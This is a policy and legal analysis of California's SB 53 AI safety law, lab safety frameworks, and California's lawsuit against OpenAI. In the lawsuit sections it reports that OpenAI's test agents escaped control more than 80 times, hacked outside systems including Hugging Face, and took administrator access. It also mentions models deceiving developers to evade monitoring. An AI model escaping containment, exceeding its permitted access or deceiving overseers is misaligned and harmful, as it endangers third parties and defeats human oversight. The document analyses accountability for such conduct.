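SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could therefore train a model as dangerous as a large developer's without having to publish a framework.

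A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The legislature chose the subjects but left the lab to decide what to do about each one. A lab that set a very high capability threshold and described it clearly would probably comply.

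The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Birch's model would pose a catastrophic risk under this definition if it could shut down a power grid by itself. If a human hacker directed the model throughout, the attack might fall outside the definition even if hundreds of people died.

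Large developers have to disclose more than the framework:

- **At each release:** a public summary of the model's risk assessments, their results, the part outsiders played and the other steps the lab took under its framework.
- **Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule:** a confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
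- **Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident:** a report to the same office, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The lab may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. But it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions.

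The rule on incidents has a large gap, because an incident must generally cause death, injury or a catastrophe to qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake.

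### Changes, fines and whistleblowers

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This is much weaker than a notice period, because the lab can explain a change after making it. Birch's managers could delete a test the night before a release and give their reasons four weeks later. The state could reply that a lab must follow its published framework, so an unpublished change doesn't free it from the old rule. The statute doesn't settle the point. Anthropic's policy is stricter, since the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

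The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Birch expected to earn $60 million by releasing its model three months early, so a single fine would be less than 2% of that gain. A court would have to find 60 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to cancel out the gain. The penalty section doesn't mention any power to halt a release.

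Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The ventilator patient can't, and neither can a rival lab that followed its own framework and lost customers to one that didn't. If the attorney general is short of staff or has more urgent cases, the fine may go uncollected.

Employees have a separate right to sue if a lab punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach of the law. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for a temporary court order, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the lab may have to pay her legal fees.

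These rights cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed this group. An engineer working in sales who discovered a flaw would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 also protects an employee's reports only if they go to the attorney general, federal authorities, her managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law would therefore offer little help to a safety researcher whose employer dismissed her for discussing an incident with an outside evaluator such as METR. Even a worker who wins her case can't use this protection to make the lab run the test it skipped.

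### Two accusations against OpenAI

No court seems to have found a breach of SB 53 so far, but a watchdog group called the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of several.

The first accusation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog group argued that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its experts' opinions that this model could not, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure the ability.

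OpenAI wrote the ambiguous clause, chose the reading that allowed the release, and explained that reading in the safety report it published with the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The second accusation, which concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, is harder to answer. Under it, OpenAI assesses each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

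OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework. But according to the Midas Project, that older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about all summer.

If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it should have summarised them publicly, because SB 53 requires a public summary of the assessments a lab makes under its framework. If it didn't assign them, it apparently failed to follow the framework. OpenAI may have an unpublished answer, but this dispute involves much less judgement than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a document includes a tier.

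It is also unclear how a court would count the violations. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted as one, there would be twelve violations (3 × 4) and the maximum would be $12 million.

### How other governments do it

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike these laws, the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies must obey the AI Act, the law behind it, whether or not they sign the code.

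| | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What is the sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The lab, on ten subjects chosen by the state | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The lab, in a published framework | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
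| EU code of practice | Signatories set their own risk tiers, within detailed measures in the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is the only one in the table that grows with the company. For a lab with $50 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 maximum fines under SB 53. The AI Office also sees the lab's framework and its reports on individual models, so it can challenge a weak threshold before anything goes wrong. In California, a lab that faithfully follows a weak framework complies with SB 53.

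### What deception law adds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The business made a statement, left something out or did something that conveyed a message.
2. This was likely to mislead people who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The message was material, meaning that it was likely to affect people's decisions.

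California's Unfair Competition Law similarly bans "fraudulent" business practices. When the attorney general sues, he must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but he does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that a particular customer relied on its words.

SB 53 has its own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a lab's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So a lab that had good grounds to believe its test environment was sealed would have a defence under SB 53 that the Unfair Competition Law doesn't expressly provide.

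The second condition is much easier to prove when a statement is precise. The table lists three statements Birch might make to customers about its testing.

| Birch's statement | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | Almost nothing, since a court would probably treat it as opinion or sales talk |
| "We test models under close monitoring" | Evidence that the monitoring was much weaker than a reasonable person would expect |
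| "We monitor at least 99% of test sessions" | Logs showing that Birch monitored 9,000 of 10,000 sessions |

The logs in the last row prove the third statement false because 90% is less than 99%. They don't settle whether the second is false, since Birch could call an expert to testify that 90% counts as close monitoring by the industry's standards. A precise statement is easier to prove false because more possible facts would contradict it.

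After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general wrote in a joint letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was really secure and isolated. That description is fairly precise, since one escape is enough to show that an environment wasn't isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

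Even so, a deception claim about isolation would need a statement that OpenAI made before the attack, since a later one could not have misled anyone beforehand. Materiality may be even harder to prove, because the escaped models were experimental and OpenAI's customers were paying for released ones. The state would have to show that reasonable customers care how a company tests products they can't yet buy. A hospital probably does, because an escaped model might attack its network, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays may never have thought about it.

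### Whether liability rewards vague frameworks

If precise statements are easier to enforce, a lab's lawyers have a reason to make its framework vague. Birch could replace "1,000 simulated attacks" with "appropriate testing" and make both SB 53 and deception law much harder to use against it. It could also show regulators a cautious document and keep a separate, more ambitious one that it labels voluntary.

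Some labs have done the second of these. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". The first line of the July 2026 version still describes the policy as voluntary. OpenAI split its documents in May, three months after the dispute over the wording of the Preparedness Framework, and described the new one as "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

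There is less evidence that the law made frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic didn't list liability among its reasons, and it was already labelling some safeguards "non-binding" in 2024. It had also endorsed SB 53, citing penalties for companies that broke the commitments in their frameworks as one of the bill's merits.

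OpenAI's documents are evidence against the worry. Its legal framework has numbered tiers and covers manipulation and loss of control, neither of which the Preparedness Framework tracks in the same way. If OpenAI had wanted to promise regulators as little as possible, it could have left the tiers out. But the tiers also allowed the Midas Project to make its clearest accusation. The next revision will be a better test of the worry, which will look exaggerated if OpenAI keeps the tiers and publishes the results, and well founded if it replaces the tiers with "a risk assessment as appropriate".

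The fines alone are probably too small to explain how labs write their frameworks. If Birch thought it had a 5% chance of breaking a precise rule and paying the maximum, the expected cost would be $50,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Birch's lawyers would worry more about investors' lawsuits, bad press and a long investigation. But labs also have a reason to be specific, because a framework that promises nothing definite won't reassure hospitals, recruits or legislators.

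Labelling a document voluntary may also protect a lab less than it hopes. SB 53 defines a framework by its content: documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both fit that description. The attorney general could argue that the duty to comply covers them whatever the companies call them, and OpenAI's description of the Preparedness Framework as its foundation would support this argument. The companies would reply that the duty covers only the document they published to comply with SB 53. No court seems to have decided this. But the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies both to documents labelled voluntary and to those published under the law.

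### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", without naming the Preparedness Framework or appealing to OpenAI's mission.

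That allegation supports the state's claim of deception. The state says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments that could contain them. If OpenAI was ignoring its own policies at the time, those assurances were misleading. The state can make this claim even if the policies themselves aren't legally binding.

The complaint's introduction gives several other facts as evidence:

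- OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while experimenting with its models.
- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
- By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.
- Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access.
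- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been harmless. The number is still bad for OpenAI if the company was telling the public that its oversight was constant while these incidents were happening.

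The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the state sued partly because it could not find out through subpoenas what had happened.

### Statements made and harm owed to anyone

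The two claims rest on different duties. If OpenAI had never told anyone how it tested its models, the state would have no misleading assurances to complain about, and that part of the unfair competition claim would fail. The rest of that claim might survive, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful and unfair practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said.

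A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that poisons a river. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing that way. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office said the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

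The deception claim fits the commitment view because OpenAI's duty to be honest about its safeguards comes from having invited people to trust them. The nuisance claim fits the general-ethics view because it would apply equally to Birch, which promised nothing, and it protects the ventilator patient even if she has never read anything an AI company wrote.

The nuisance claim is also the less certain of the two. Courts are used to treating continual harm, such as a factory polluting a river, as a nuisance. A series of separate computer intrusions is less familiar, and OpenAI could argue that each one affected particular organisations that can sue for themselves. The state's best answer is that the danger is continuous, because any system connected to the internet could be attacked next. OpenAI's description of the attack makes that easier to argue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,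 alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get round technical controls without proper safeguards. But OpenAI wrote this after the attack, so it doesn't prove what the company knew beforehand.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 100 misleading statements, each defendant would owe $250,000, but if it counted 100,000 misled customers, each would owe $250 million. An order to change its practices could matter more than the money, because a judge could require particular safeguards during testing and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ignored them.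 SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for a comparable order, which may be one reason the state relied on older laws.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that California was targeting one company for a problem all the leading labs have found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify misaligned behaviour.

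The first part of this reply is a weak defence to the deception claim, since other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's assurances true. It is stronger against the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what a careful lab would have done. If nobody knew how to contain such models, perhaps OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals. But the state can answer that a lab shouldn't run a model with the safeguards off if it doesn't know how to contain it. The improvements since July help OpenAI if the court is deciding how strict an order to impose, but they also suggest that OpenAI could have taken some of the missing precautions earlier.

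### Washington's part

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. The FTC could treat a safety framework as a statement to consumers, just as California could. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks that order. If a lab agreed to such an order, its voluntary rules might become specific federal obligations.

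The White House accord that six technology companies signed the day before calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Deception law could still give it some effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls under the accord, and no auditor had, the company would have made a false statement of fact. A deception case would be much harder if the company never hired an auditor and said nothing about it.

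Congress could change these rules. Reuters reported that some federal legislators want to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak federal statute could leave labs with fewer enforceable duties than they now have in California.

### Standards that the lab doesn't write

SB 53's main weakness is that the lab writes the rule the state enforces. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a very low floor. In his description, a company adopts a plan of its choice, can change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. If California set minimum standards itself, a lab could no longer reduce its duties by putting less in its framework.

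*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November on how to implement SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. It defends the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim, on the grounds that AI changes quickly, so a rule written too early may lock in a bad method and one written too late leaves people exposed. It also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. One of the thirteen writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

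A state standard for how detailed frameworks must be could avoid most of the danger they describe. California could require every threshold to come with a named test, a pass mark and a date, and still let the lab choose all three. Birch could then use 1,000 simulated attacks or some better method, but it could not just write "appropriate testing". It could still set a pass mark that almost any model would meet.

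To prevent that, the state would have to set some pass marks itself, or appoint reviewers who could reject a lab's choice. It would then need experts who can judge whether a simulated power grid is realistic, and many of the most knowledgeable people work for the labs. SB 53 is only a limited start. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers, but it doesn't have to recommend a safe threshold.
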